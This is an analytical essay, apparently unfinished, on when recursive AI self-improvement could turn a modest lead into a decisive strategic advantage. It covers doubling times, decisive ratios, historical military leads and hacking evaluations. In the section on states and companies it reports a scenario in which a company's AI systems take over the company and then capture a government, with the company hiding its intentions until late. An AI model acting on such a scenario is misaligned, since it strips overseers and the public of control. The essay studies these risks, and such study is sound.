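# When would a recursive self-improvement loop give its leader a decisive strategic advantage? Returns, cycle times and the doubling-time criterion

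## The question and the quantities it turns on

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do part of the research that produces better AI systems. Suppose one AI developer is six months ahead of another and begins to use its models to build their successors, which speeds up its progress. The follower will be able to do the same six months later. By then the leader may be so far ahead that nothing the follower does matters, or the follower may still be six months behind and about as serious a rival as before. Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues warn in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) that the process could turn modest leads into decisive ones. Whether it would do so in a given case depends on a handful of quantities, and one can estimate most of them at least roughly.

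### The loop and what stays outside it

A developer trains a model and runs many copies of it to write research code, run experiments and propose what to try next. Some of this research yields better algorithms, which make models cheaper to train or run. The developer uses those algorithms to train the next model, which then does more or better research. Much of the loop's power comes from the ability to copy the model. Chan and colleagues estimate that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

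Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of such loops, applies the term when AI does any share of the work, even if people still do nearly all of it. The wider sense is more useful here because a lead can start to change long before AI does all the work.

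AI is already speeding up AI development at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In August 2026 the company reported that AI systems were completing 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from about 1% earlier in the year. METR, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026). METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says that some observers see developments of this kind as the early stages of a self-improvement loop, while others see something closer to the spreadsheet replacing paper. The loop matters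 if each speed-up helps bring about the next, and a near doubling of the pace doesn't settle whether that is happening, because a good tool can also double people's pace once without leading to further speed-ups.

A self-improvement loop produces some of its inputs slowly or not at all. Chips are the most obvious example. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates the software loop from the loops that run through chip technology and chip production, and those involve factories. Data is another example. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that a system can make its own calculations faster and more accurate by working on itself, but has to interact with the world to get new data.

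Human judgement is a less stable case because the loop is gradually taking it over. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. The company has also tested Claude on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

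### Good's argument and Bostrom's formula

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added that this machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also guessed that if someone could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

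Good's argument implies that machines would design successively better machines, but it doesn't establish how fast. It is consistent with each machine taking ten years to design a slightly better one, or an afternoon. It also leaves open what happens to whoever is second to build such a machine.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, proposed a formula for the speed:

dI/dt = O / R

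Here I is the system's intelligence and dI/dt is the rate at which it grows. O is optimization power, the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. R is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. When recalcitrance is high, even a lot of effort improves the system only a little. The effort comes from the system itself, the project that runs it and the rest of the world. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which the system starts to contribute more than the other two combined.

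Well before crossover, the loop has little effect. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, gives an example in *Superintelligence 6* (2014). If Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours on searches, the company saves 0.05% of its work time, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Grace adds that if most of a project's improvement still comes from the rest of the world, then the rest of the world, including its rivals, is probably improving about as fast. Anthropic's 26% seems to fall short of crossover, although a share of tasks is only a loose proxy for a share of the effort that counts.

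After crossover, the speed of improvement depends heavily on how recalcitrance changes. Bostrom works through two cases. In the first, recalcitrance is constant and all the effort comes from the system, in proportion to its intelligence. Intelligence then grows in proportion to its current level, which makes the growth exponential. In the second, recalcitrance falls as the inverse of intelligence, and steady outside effort has been doubling the system's capacity every 18 months before crossover. At crossover, the system begins adding its own effort. Capacity then doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its crossover level within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite in the equation at 18 months. Bostrom means this as an illustration and expects physical limits to break the pattern before the 18 months are up.

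Benthall adds the opposite case, in which recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence. Because effort and resistance then grow together, the rate of improvement levels off and there is no explosion. He correctly objects that Bostrom provides no units for any of this, and Bostrom himself describes the expression as merely qualitative. Benthall also writes, unfairly, that Bostrom doesn't mention rising recalcitrance. Bostrom does discuss easy improvements running out, though neither of his worked cases includes this.

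If A is capability and the system's effort is proportional to A, all these cases fit the equation dA/dt = kA^p, where k is a constant that sets the pace and p is the returns exponent. Constant recalcitrance gives p = 1, recalcitrance that falls as 1/A gives p = 2 once outside effort is negligible, and recalcitrance that rises in proportion to A gives p = 0. Much of the dispute about intelligence explosions is about the value of p. If p is above 1 (superlinear returns), each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, and if p is below 1 (sublinear returns), each takes longer.

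### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". He treats as a separate question whether the holder would use this lead to suppress its competitors and form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the time and the opposition. According to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder to achieve than destruction, according to the entry, because it may require safety from present and future attacks. By that standard, a developer whose models could wreck every rival's power grid would not have a decisive strategic advantage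 if the rivals could still strike back.

Extreme capability does not guarantee a decisive strategic advantage either. Grace imagines an AI program whose copies together far outperform the rest of humanity. In this scenario, different parties across society control different copies, so nobody dominates. Only someone who can act as a unit, such as a company, a state or a coalition, can hold the advantage.

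Bostrom argues that whether one project gets far ahead of the others depends on how long AI takes to go from human-level to vastly superhuman. If the transition takes days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second starts. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If it takes months or a few years, either could happen, so a six-month lead is worth analyzing mainly in this range.

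### Lead, ratio and doubling time

Comparing two developers' capability requires a numerical measure, and a common choice is effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose the leader and the follower each have 50 units of chips. The leader's algorithms are four times as efficient as a baseline, and the follower's are twice as efficient as that baseline. The leader then has an effective compute of 200 and the follower 100. The follower could reach 200 by doubling the efficiency of its algorithms or by buying another 50 units of chips.

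If it will take the follower six months to reach 200, the leader's lead in time is six months. The capability ratio, which is the leader's capability divided by the follower's at the same moment, is 2. The doubling time is how long capability takes to double at its current rate of growth, so for the follower it is also six months. (A developer that improves by 10% a month has a doubling time of about 7.3 months.)

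One of these quantities can change while another stays the same. Suppose the leader's doubling time falls to three months because its models now help with the research, while the follower's stays at six. Half a year later, the leader has gone from 200 to 800 and the follower from 100 to 200. The follower is still six months behind, since it has just reached the leader's earlier level, but the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 4. At its old pace, the follower would now need a year to reach 800, or six months if it started an equally effective loop of its own.

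The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's can fall while the absolute gap between them grows. Suppose the leader has 10 and the follower 5, and later they have 110 and 100. The gap has grown from 5 to 10, but the ratio has fallen from 2 to 1.1, because the leader's capability grew elevenfold and the follower's twentyfold. The ratio rises only while the leader's capability grows by a larger percentage than the follower's, and a chart of the absolute gap can hide when it doesn't.

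### Why the choice of measure matters

Whether progress in chess programs looks linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Players' strength is usually measured in Elo points, and on that scale chess programs have improved roughly linearly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic strength score, and that the ratio of two players' scores gives the odds that one beats the other. On the standard scale, a 400-point difference changes those odds tenfold. A program that gains 100 points every year therefore improves linearly in Elo, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by about 1.8 each year.

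The ratio between two developers also depends on the scale. If one has an effective compute of 1,000 and the other 100, the ratio is 10, but on a base-10 logarithmic scale the values are 3 and 2, and the ratio is 1.5. Similarly, a system that fails on one task in 10,000 averages 100 times as many tasks between failures as a system that fails on one in 100, but gets only about 1% more tasks right. A claim that a ratio of ten would be decisive therefore means nothing without a stated measure. The lead in time doesn't depend on the scale in this way, because any two scales that rank systems in the same order give the same date for when the follower will reach the leader's present level.

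People who model the loop often measure progress by the efficiency of AI software, holding the stock of chips fixed. This avoids having to define intelligence, which has no agreed definition, and it ties the loop's output to its input. Once a model can do research as well as a person, the amount of AI research labour is the available computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If each copy needs half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many researchers.

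Efficiency is an imperfect proxy for intelligence. Doubling the number of researchers doesn't make any of them smarter, so *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes what models based on efficiency produce as a "labour explosion". That understates the possibilities in one respect, since the AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. But it may also overstate them, because recent progress has relied heavily on training with tasks whose answers a computer can check, and in fields without such checks even unlimited effective compute might not be enough. Efficiency is an even weaker proxy for power. A developer whose software becomes ten times as efficient still has no soldiers and owns no more factories than before.

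To judge whether a particular leader would gain a decisive advantage, one first has to decide what capability ratio would be decisive and how long it would have to last. The second step is to compare the leader's doubling time with its lead in time. The third is to estimate from evidence the returns to self-improvement, which determine whether the doubling time will shrink or lengthen as capability rises, and the cycle time and step size, which limit how quickly that can happen. The last two steps are to ask whether the lead will survive copying, theft and hiring, and how far growth can run before the follower catches up.

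## How large an advantage would be decisive

The first step in an assessment is to choose two numbers. The decisive ratio, ρ, is the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's that is assumed to be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. The time needed to act, W, is how long the leader must hold that ratio to make use of it. Suppose ρ is 10, and the leader passes ten times the follower's capability in March and drops below that again in September. Those six months are enough if the leader needs two months to disable its rivals' defences, but not if it needs three years to build an army of robots.

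The early history of nuclear weapons shows why W matters. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) points out that the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb, even though it had spies in the Manhattan Project. During those years the ratio of American to Soviet nuclear weapons was infinite, yet the United States didn't come to dominate the world. It may not have wanted to, but four years may also have been too short to build enough bombs and bombers to defeat a huge country.

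The two numbers depend on each other, since a leader with a larger ratio can probably act faster. Neither has an agreed value, so one has to choose them based on history or economics, and both approaches have problems.

### What a 30-year lead was worth

Kokotajlo compares the military strength of states on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead (a strength ratio of 10) means about a 90% chance of winning. He guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than Poland, and about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state was at least 400 points stronger than the whole world had been 30 years earlier.

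Kokotajlo's evidence is mostly about weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made those steamships obsolete in turn. By "obsolete" he means that one new ship could defeat all the old ones together. He argues that in a dogfight between aircraft built 30 years apart, only ammunition would limit the newer side. He says he is no historian, but his basic point is plausible: the great powers of the industrial era checked one another largely because none of them got 30 years ahead.

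Kokotajlo assumes that the arrival of advanced AI will resemble the industrial revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. Thirty years of progress would then take 0.3 to 3 years, so a lead of that length should be decisive. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he reports a mistake in his argument that a project could keep such a lead, but stands by his estimate of how long a lead would be enough.

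One objection is that military strength depends on supplies. Germany in 1939 probably had too little fuel and ammunition in reserve to conquer western Europe without imports, some of which came from the Soviet Union. If Germany had been sent back to 1910, the rest of Europe could not have produced fuel and steel in the quantity or quality its forces required. It might have won before its fuel ran out, or rebuilt the industry it captured within a year or two. Still, the outcome is much less certain than a comparison of tanks and aircraft would suggest. An AI developer with a long lead would have the same problem if it still depended on others for chips, electricity and spare parts.

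Dividing 30 years by the speed-up also assumes that everything speeds up together. If shipyards, armies and laboratories all run 100 times faster, a leader can do in 0.3 years what used to take 30. But a self-improvement loop that runs mainly in software might speed up AI research 100 times while shipyards work no faster than before. The leader would then be 30 years ahead in software but have less than four months to use that lead, and shipyards couldn't build a battleship in that time.

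The historical argument gives a lead in years, which one can convert into a ratio by assuming a growth rate. At 2 to 3% a year, output grows by a factor of 1.8 to 2.4 in 30 years. If a 30-year lead was enough, an output ratio of about 2 was enough, as long as the larger output included the newer weapons. By Kokotajlo's Elo estimate, the ratio in military strength was at least 10. The value of ρ for the same lead therefore depends heavily on whether one measures output or military strength.

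### Half of the world's output

A reader's comment on Kokotajlo's review proposes control of more than half of world output as an upper bound on the advantage needed. An AI system with that much could probably take over by ordinary military force, without unproven persuasion or manipulation technology. If such technology works, a smaller advantage would be enough.

How much a leader must grow to reach this bound depends heavily on its starting size. Let s be the leader's initial share of world output, and suppose it grows by a factor g relative to everyone else. Its new share is gs / (gs + 1 − s), which exceeds one half when

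g > (1 − s) / s

A state with a quarter of world output would have to grow threefold relative to the rest of the world. A company that produces $100 billion a year in a $100 trillion world economy would have to grow about a thousandfold. If the follower starts at the same size as the leader and only keeps pace with the rest of the world, this relative growth factor, g, is also the final ratio of the leader's output to the follower's.

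Half of world output may not be a true upper bound, though. It is a good measure of who would win a long war of production, but a rival with nuclear weapons can avoid conquest without winning such a war.

### Decisive economic advantage

Economic growth could also make a modest lead decisive without a single moment when the leader crosses a threshold. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study, Sytsma (2026) describes a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which an initial lead in AI widens by itself until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time. He models two blocs of countries and assumes that AI can replace human labour completely.

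The core of the model has two gaps between leader and follower, both on a logarithmic scale. One is in the quality of their technology (x) and the other in how widely they deploy it (z). Once any temporary head start is over, and if there is enough hardware, the gaps change as follows (the letters here differ from Sytsma's):

dx/dt = −ax + bz

dz/dt = cx − ez

The first gap shrinks at rate a as the follower copies the leader's technology, and the second at rate e as the leader runs out of new places to use it. The other two terms widen the gaps, because deployment produces data and experience that improve the technology (b), and better technology leads to more deployment (c). The lead widens if bc is greater than ae. Suppose each gap would close at 20% a year on its own, so that ae is 0.04. The follower catches up if b and c are both 0.1, since bc is then 0.01, but falls further behind if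 both are 0.3, since bc is then 0.09.

In this model, recursive self-improvement is a negative value of a, which means that a gap in technology makes itself larger. The lead then widens whatever the other values are. But a lead can also widen without recursive self-improvement, as in the example with b and c at 0.3.

A shortage of chips and data centres slows the leader down at first, because a bloc can't deploy AI without them. But if the leader invests its extra income in hardware, it can deploy more AI, improve its technology and earn still more, while the poorer follower can't afford to keep up. In the model, slow capital markets delay this but don't prevent it when hardware is plentiful.

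Sytsma picks out the extreme cases by counting the simulations in which the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. To get there, the leader's income must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. A leader with 100 times the follower's income that invested 10% of it in hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire output on hardware every year. The technology gap was self-widening in 96% of these cases, and those took about ten years on average to reach the 100-fold mark. On this evidence, W for the economic route to dominance is measured in years, even with self-improvement.

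About 80% of all the simulations diverged, but this isn't the probability of divergence in the real world. Sytsma drew the technology feedback evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so more than 60% of the runs had a self-widening gap by assumption. He also says explicitly that by a decisive economic advantage he doesn't mean the power to coerce. Whether a much richer bloc could force its will on a poorer one depends on institutions, deterrence and strategic choices, none of which are in the model.

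### States, companies and capture

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepts that a major state could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. He doesn't think a company could do the same, according to *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

One reason to agree with him is that a large state is perhaps two doublings away from half of world output, while a large company is about ten away. A company also faces a dilemma over funding. If it sells its technology, others benefit from it, and if it keeps the technology to itself, competitors that do sell will have more to spend on chips. A state can avoid this by taxing the whole economy to fund a secret project.

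Kokotajlo replies that small groups often gain control of much larger ones. Hernán Cortés, for example, landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred men and had overthrown the Aztec empire within about three years, with a great deal of help from local allies. Kokotajlo imagines a company using advanced AI to take over the American government through lobbying, activism and some skulduggery rather than by fighting, usually after the company's own AI systems have taken over the company.

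If capture works, the company needs a large enough advantage in persuasion, hacking or political strategy to get past the state's safeguards, but it doesn't need to outproduce the state. Nobody knows what ratio in effective compute would give it that advantage. But a government that notices what is happening can nationalize the company or cut off its electricity without any advanced AI. Christiano's distinction therefore seems right for open conflict, while Kokotajlo's reply matters most if the company can hide its intentions until late.

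### Why the same ratio can mean total or negligible power

A given ratio in effective compute or software efficiency can be overwhelming in one task and almost worthless in another.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from a simulated company network designed to be its hardest hacking test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, with a median time of 42.6 hours and cost of $429. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the network.

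The network was easier to attack than a well-defended real one. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no humans defended the network, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems sooner than intended. The difference between the two models is still striking.

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were much closer on other hacking tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, while neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. The ratio in effective compute between the two models, whatever it was, made the difference between never and always succeeding on one test, roughly doubled the success rate on another, and made no difference on a third.

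When an attack takes many steps, a steady improvement in reliability can look useless for a long time and then suddenly become decisive. Suppose an attack has 50 steps and fails if any of them fails. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 0.5% of its attacks. At 99% per step it completes about 60%, and at 99.9% about 95%. Once the success rate is near 100%, another tenfold cut in the error rate per step adds very little. This is only a sketch, because real models can retry a failed step.

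Tasks that depend on factories, experiments or troops are different. Suppose a project needs H years of thinking and B years of building, and that the leader thinks r times as fast as the follower but builds at the same speed. The leader then needs

H / r + B

years. With one year of design and three of construction, the follower takes four years. A leader that thinks ten times as fast takes 3.1 years, and one that thinks a thousand times as fast takes just over 3. Increasing the ratio a hundredfold has saved about five weeks. Sytsma uses construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip plants and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres, so these are realistic delays.

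Experiments can impose a similar limit. If a material takes a year to show whether it corrodes, a thousand times as many AI researchers can plan a better test but still have to wait for the result. The leader also can't occupy a city without soldiers or robots. It might get around some of these limits with better simulations, or with robots that build faster than people, but it would have to build the robots first.

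The fastest routes to a decisive advantage are therefore through computer networks and people's decisions, but a software advantage may not last. In AISI's 2025 tests, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on hacking, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later found narrower gaps. The institute thinks that open-weight models could match the Astra models' hacking ability in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. Anyone with this lead in hacking would have about a year at most to exploit it.

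### What rivals can do in the meantime

Rivals can respond to a growing lead by joining forces. Suppose the leader has 600 units of effective compute and three followers have 100 each. The leader has six times as much as any one follower, but only twice as much as all three combined if they pool their chips and algorithms. A leader that needs twice the effective compute of a coalition of three equal rivals therefore needs six times that of each rival.

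Kokotajlo doubts that such coalitions would form easily. He thinks AI research depends on a few exceptional people talking face to face, which makes sharing it harder than ordinary trade. This argument is less convincing if progress depends mostly on chips, which allies can pool by contract. He also argues, correctly, that a successful coalition is another project and could gain a decisive advantage itself, but that doesn't help the original leader.

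Deterrence also raises ρ, because the leader has to stop almost every warhead that a nuclear-armed follower could launch in retaliation. If the follower can launch 300 warheads and the leader has a 99% chance of stopping each one, the leader should expect three to get through. At 99.9%, there is still about a 26% chance that at least one does. A leader who won't accept this risk needs an enormous advantage in missile defence, which requires sensors and interceptors as well as good software, so it's possible that no ratio in effective compute would be enough by itself.

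Sabotage mainly affects how much time the leader has. A follower that expects to fall hopelessly behind has a reason to attack early, for example by hacking or bombing the leader's data centres. If the attack works, the leader's capability drops and the ratio may never reach ρ. Even without an attack, the leader has to act before its rivals understand how far ahead it is, which could leave it much less time than its technical lead would otherwise give it. Secrecy helps, but buying chips and electricity on a huge scale is hard to hide.

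Defenders can also reduce a leader's advantage without having an equally capable AI. Engadget reports that after the AISI result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to take old systems offline. A machine with no network connection is much harder to attack, even for a far more capable model.

How well late countermeasures work depends on what is driving the lead. Sytsma took simulations that were heading for a 100-fold income gap and, once the gap reached fivefold, let the follower restrict the leader's access to advanced chips and slow the leader's build-up of infrastructure. At medium strength, this response prevented the 100-fold gap in 67.5% of cases where the technology gap was not self-widening. When the technology gap was self-widening, the same response worked in only 6.2% of cases, and a stronger version in 11.5%. A follower facing a self-improvement loop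 would have to act well before the income gap reached fivefold.

### Three illustrative values

The evidence doesn't establish a single value of ρ, so it makes sense to test any scenario with several. A ratio as low as 2 might be enough for a large state with divided rivals and a technology that makes older defences useless. A ratio of 10 matches Kokotajlo's 400 Elo points. A ratio of 1,000 suits a company that starts out tiny compared with the world economy, or a leader that has to overcome nuclear deterrence.

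The table shows two interpretations of each value of ρ. If ρ is a ratio of fighting strength, the chance of winning is ρ / (1 + ρ), shown in the second column. If ρ is the leader's growth in output relative to everyone else, the third column shows the starting share of world output from which the leader would reach half.

| Decisive ratio ρ | Chance of winning a conflict | Starting share of world output |
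|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

These are illustrations, and a ratio of 10 in effective compute could give much more or much less than a 91% chance of winning. A reasonable value for W is one month if the takeover runs entirely through computer networks, and three years if it needs new chip plants or an army of robots.

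## Comparing the doubling time with the lead

With a value for ρ, one can work out how fast the leader must improve for its lead in time to be decisive. Suppose that the leader's capability doubles every D months, and that the follower passes through the same levels of capability L months later. The follower is then where the leader was L months ago. Since then the leader has doubled its capability L/D times, so

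capability ratio = 2^(L/D)

A leader with a six-month lead and a two-month doubling time has doubled three times since it was where the follower is now, which makes it eight times as capable. The ratio is at least ρ when

L ≥ D × log₂ ρ

Here log₂ ρ is the number of doublings it takes to multiply capability by ρ. It is 1 for a ratio of 2, about 3.3 for a ratio of 10, and about 10 for a ratio of 1,000.

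If a leader's doubling time is shorter than its lead, the ratio is above 2, but that alone doesn't show that the leader has pulled away. With a six-month lead and a five-month doubling time, for example, the ratio is 2.3. The table shows the longest doubling time at which each lead reaches each ratio.

| Lead in time | ρ = 2 | ρ = 10 | ρ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 91 days | 27 days | 9 days |
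| 6 months | 183 days | 55 days | 18 days |
| 12 months | 365 days | 110 days | 37 days |

In the middle cell, the lead is six months, or about 182.5 days, and a tenfold increase takes 3.32 doublings. For all of them to fit into the lead, each can take at most 182.5 / 3.32 = 55 days.

An error in ρ matters relatively little because the number of doublings required depends on the logarithm of ρ. Raising ρ from 10 to 1,000 only triples that number. Errors in the doubling time or the lead matter much more, since halving the doubling time or doubling the lead squares the capability ratio. With a six-month lead, the ratio is 4 if capability doubles every 3 months, 16 if every 1.5 months, and 256 if every 0.75 months.

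If D and L stay the same, so does the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's. A leader that is twice as capable as its follower today will still be twice as capable after both have improved a millionfold. Self-improvement can therefore make a modest lead decisive only by shortening the doubling time or lengthening the lead. If a leader's pace rises 1.9-fold, as METR found at Anthropic, and its lead in time doesn't change, a ratio of 2 will grow to about 3.7.

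### When the doubling time is changing

If growth is speeding up or slowing down, one has to count the doublings the leader actually made during the last L months. When the doubling time is D(s) at date s, the leader is making 1/D(s) doublings a month. The number it has made by date t since the follower's present level is

N = ∫ ds / D(s), from s = t − L to s = t

The ratio is 2^N, and it reaches ρ when N is at least log₂ ρ. If D is constant, N is simply L/D.

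Suppose a leader is six months ahead. Its doubling time was six months for the first three of those months, two months for the next two, and half a month for the last one. It made half a doubling, then one, then two, for a total of 3.5 doublings and a ratio of about 11. Using only the current doubling time of half a month would give 12 doublings and a ratio of 4,096.

If the same months came in reverse order, the leader would have had its fastest month first and since slowed to a doubling time of six months. It would still have made 3.5 doublings and the ratio would still be 11, but calculating from the current doubling time would give a ratio of only 2.

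Today's doubling time shows where the ratio will end up if the present pace lasts for another full L. The first leader would have to keep doubling every half month for five more months to reach a ratio of 4,096. The second leader's ratio will drop below 10 in about three days, as its fast month passes out of the six-month window, and will be down to 2 in three months. Even if a ratio of 10 is decisive, three days is much less than the month that a takeover through computer networks might take.

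Bostrom's illustration of falling recalcitrance shows how the doubling time can mislead. Capability doubles every 18 months before crossover, but the next doubling takes 7.5 months. For a developer six months ahead, the 18-month figure gives a ratio of 1.26 between the leader's capability and the follower's. Solving Bostrom's equation for a follower on the same path gives a ratio of about 1.8 at the end of the 7.5-month doubling. The leader is then less than 11 months from the point where the equation gives infinite capability, even though neither ratio looks decisive.

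### Takeoff duration and the gap between projects

Bostrom instead compares the lead with the length of the whole transition from human-level to strongly superhuman AI, which he calls the takeoff. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, he describes a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one. Grace reconstructs his argument for this in *Superintelligence 6* but says she doesn't think it holds.

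To estimate the likely gap between projects, Bostrom looks at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. The second country was about 49 months behind on the fission bomb, 36 on the fusion bomb, 4 on launching a satellite, 1 on launching a person, 4 on the intercontinental missile, and 60 on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. All six gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one, so he expects projects to go through a slow takeoff at the same time but not a fast one.

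The gaps vary too much for their average to be much use. For a ratio of 10, the 60-month lead would need a doubling time of about 18 months, and the one-month lead would need one of nine days. These projects also required rockets or bomb factories, which software doesn't. Bostrom suggests that mathematical inventions such as public-key cryptography may be a closer comparison. British government cryptographers knew about public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, and academics published it in 1976 and 1978. That gap also lasted years, although the academics didn't know they were behind and weren't trying to catch up.

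Even close monitoring of the leader might not eliminate the gap. If two projects take different approaches and one approach turns out to be better, Bostrom expects that the project using the other may need many months to switch. A reader of Grace's *Superintelligence 7* objects that a rival with access to the leader's code could simply run it. Another replies that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was worse, or might have different computers.

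The doubling-time formula turns Bostrom's comparison into a number. Suppose the takeoff multiplies capability by G over a time τ, at a steady rate. If the lead is shorter than the takeoff, the ratio is

G^(L/τ)

once both projects are in the takeoff. Bostrom doesn't give a value for G, so take 1,000 as an illustration. With a six-month lead, a one-year takeoff gives a ratio of 32 and a 20-year takeoff gives 1.2. Even the 49-month American lead on the fission bomb would be worth only a ratio of about 4 in a 20-year takeoff. If the takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes before the follower starts, and the ratio is the full 1,000.

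In the one-year case, two projects can be in the takeoff together and still be far apart. Growth that speeds up during the takeoff widens the gap. In Bostrom's example, one project starts a one-year takeoff six months ahead of another. It reaches crossover after nine months and strong superintelligence only three months later, when the follower is still three months short of crossover. Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage and could disable its competitors.

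Suppose growth accelerates, with capability rising tenfold in the first nine months and a hundredfold in the last three, for the same thousandfold total. When the leader finishes, the follower is six months in and has grown by a factor of 4.6, so the ratio is about 215 instead of 32. Bostrom compares the two projects to cyclists climbing a steep hill, one behind the other. When the first reaches the top and speeds down the other side, the distance between them grows, even though the second is still the same number of seconds behind.

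The advantage in this example is also temporary. If the leader stops improving once it reaches 1,000, the ratio stays above 10 for about seven months in total, because the follower soon grows rapidly too. That is long enough for a takeover that needs one month, but not for one that needs three years of factory building. When a takeoff ends, the leader stays dominant for roughly as long as its original lead.

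### The case for gradual growth

Christiano disputes the short doubling time. In a conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects an abrupt takeoff (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he says he expects AI to become steadily more useful in each field until its output is comparable to that of people. He thinks AI would then take about a year, rather than a few weeks, to become twice as impactful. With a one-year doubling time, a six-month lead gives a ratio of about 1.4 between the leader and the follower.

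Christiano expects the pace to increase. Once AI has made the whole field of AI research twice as fast, he says, another doubling might take six months and the next one three. If each of these also doubles capability, a leader six months ahead is one and a half doublings ahead at the end of that sequence, for a ratio of 2.8. If the doubling time keeps halving, the ratio passes 10 during the sixth doubling, which takes about 11 days. A lead could therefore still become decisive from Christiano's starting point, but only after AI had been changing the world for nearly two years, which gives rivals and governments time to respond.

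Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is that world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. This is slow compared with what Yudkowsky expects, but it would be a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms. If capability grew only as fast as output, a six-month lead would make the leader 1.09 times as capable as its follower during the four-year doubling and 1.41 times as capable during the one-year doubling. Yudkowsky replies that regulation and bureaucracy could keep output on its old path until a very capable AI no longer needs anyone's permission. That is a good reason not to estimate D, the doubling time of capability, from economic statistics, but it doesn't show that capability itself will grow abruptly.

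Christiano also argues that a weaker but already very valuable AI should come first. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth raising half as much to train one that could radically transform the world. Similarly, a rival could have spent less at an earlier date to get a large military advantage, and used that advantage to seize the later project.

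How convincing this argument is depends on how many times capability doubles in six months. If it doubles once a year, the best AI is only 1.4 times as capable as the best AI from six months earlier, which could probably do much of the same work. If it doubles every two weeks, the best AI is about 8,000 times as capable. Yudkowsky expects something more like the second case, and says that AI from six months earlier would not have gone 95% of the way through a takeoff or have 95% of the resulting technology.

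Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces an average of 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out, but if it produces 1.001, the reaction grows. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000 and the second has grown by about as much. In the same way, a small improvement in an AI's research ability could turn a loop that fades out into one that keeps growing by itself. He therefore suggests that AI that is mediocre at improving itself might appear only a month, or even an hour, before AI that is great at it.

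Events have contradicted his last point. AI has been speeding up Anthropic's research since at least late 2025 but cannot yet take over its most important parts, so the mediocre stage has already lasted much longer than a month. This doesn't refute the chain-reaction argument, because a loop can be useful for years while still below the threshold. But people can now at least watch the doubling time as the loop gets stronger.

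### The case for distributed growth

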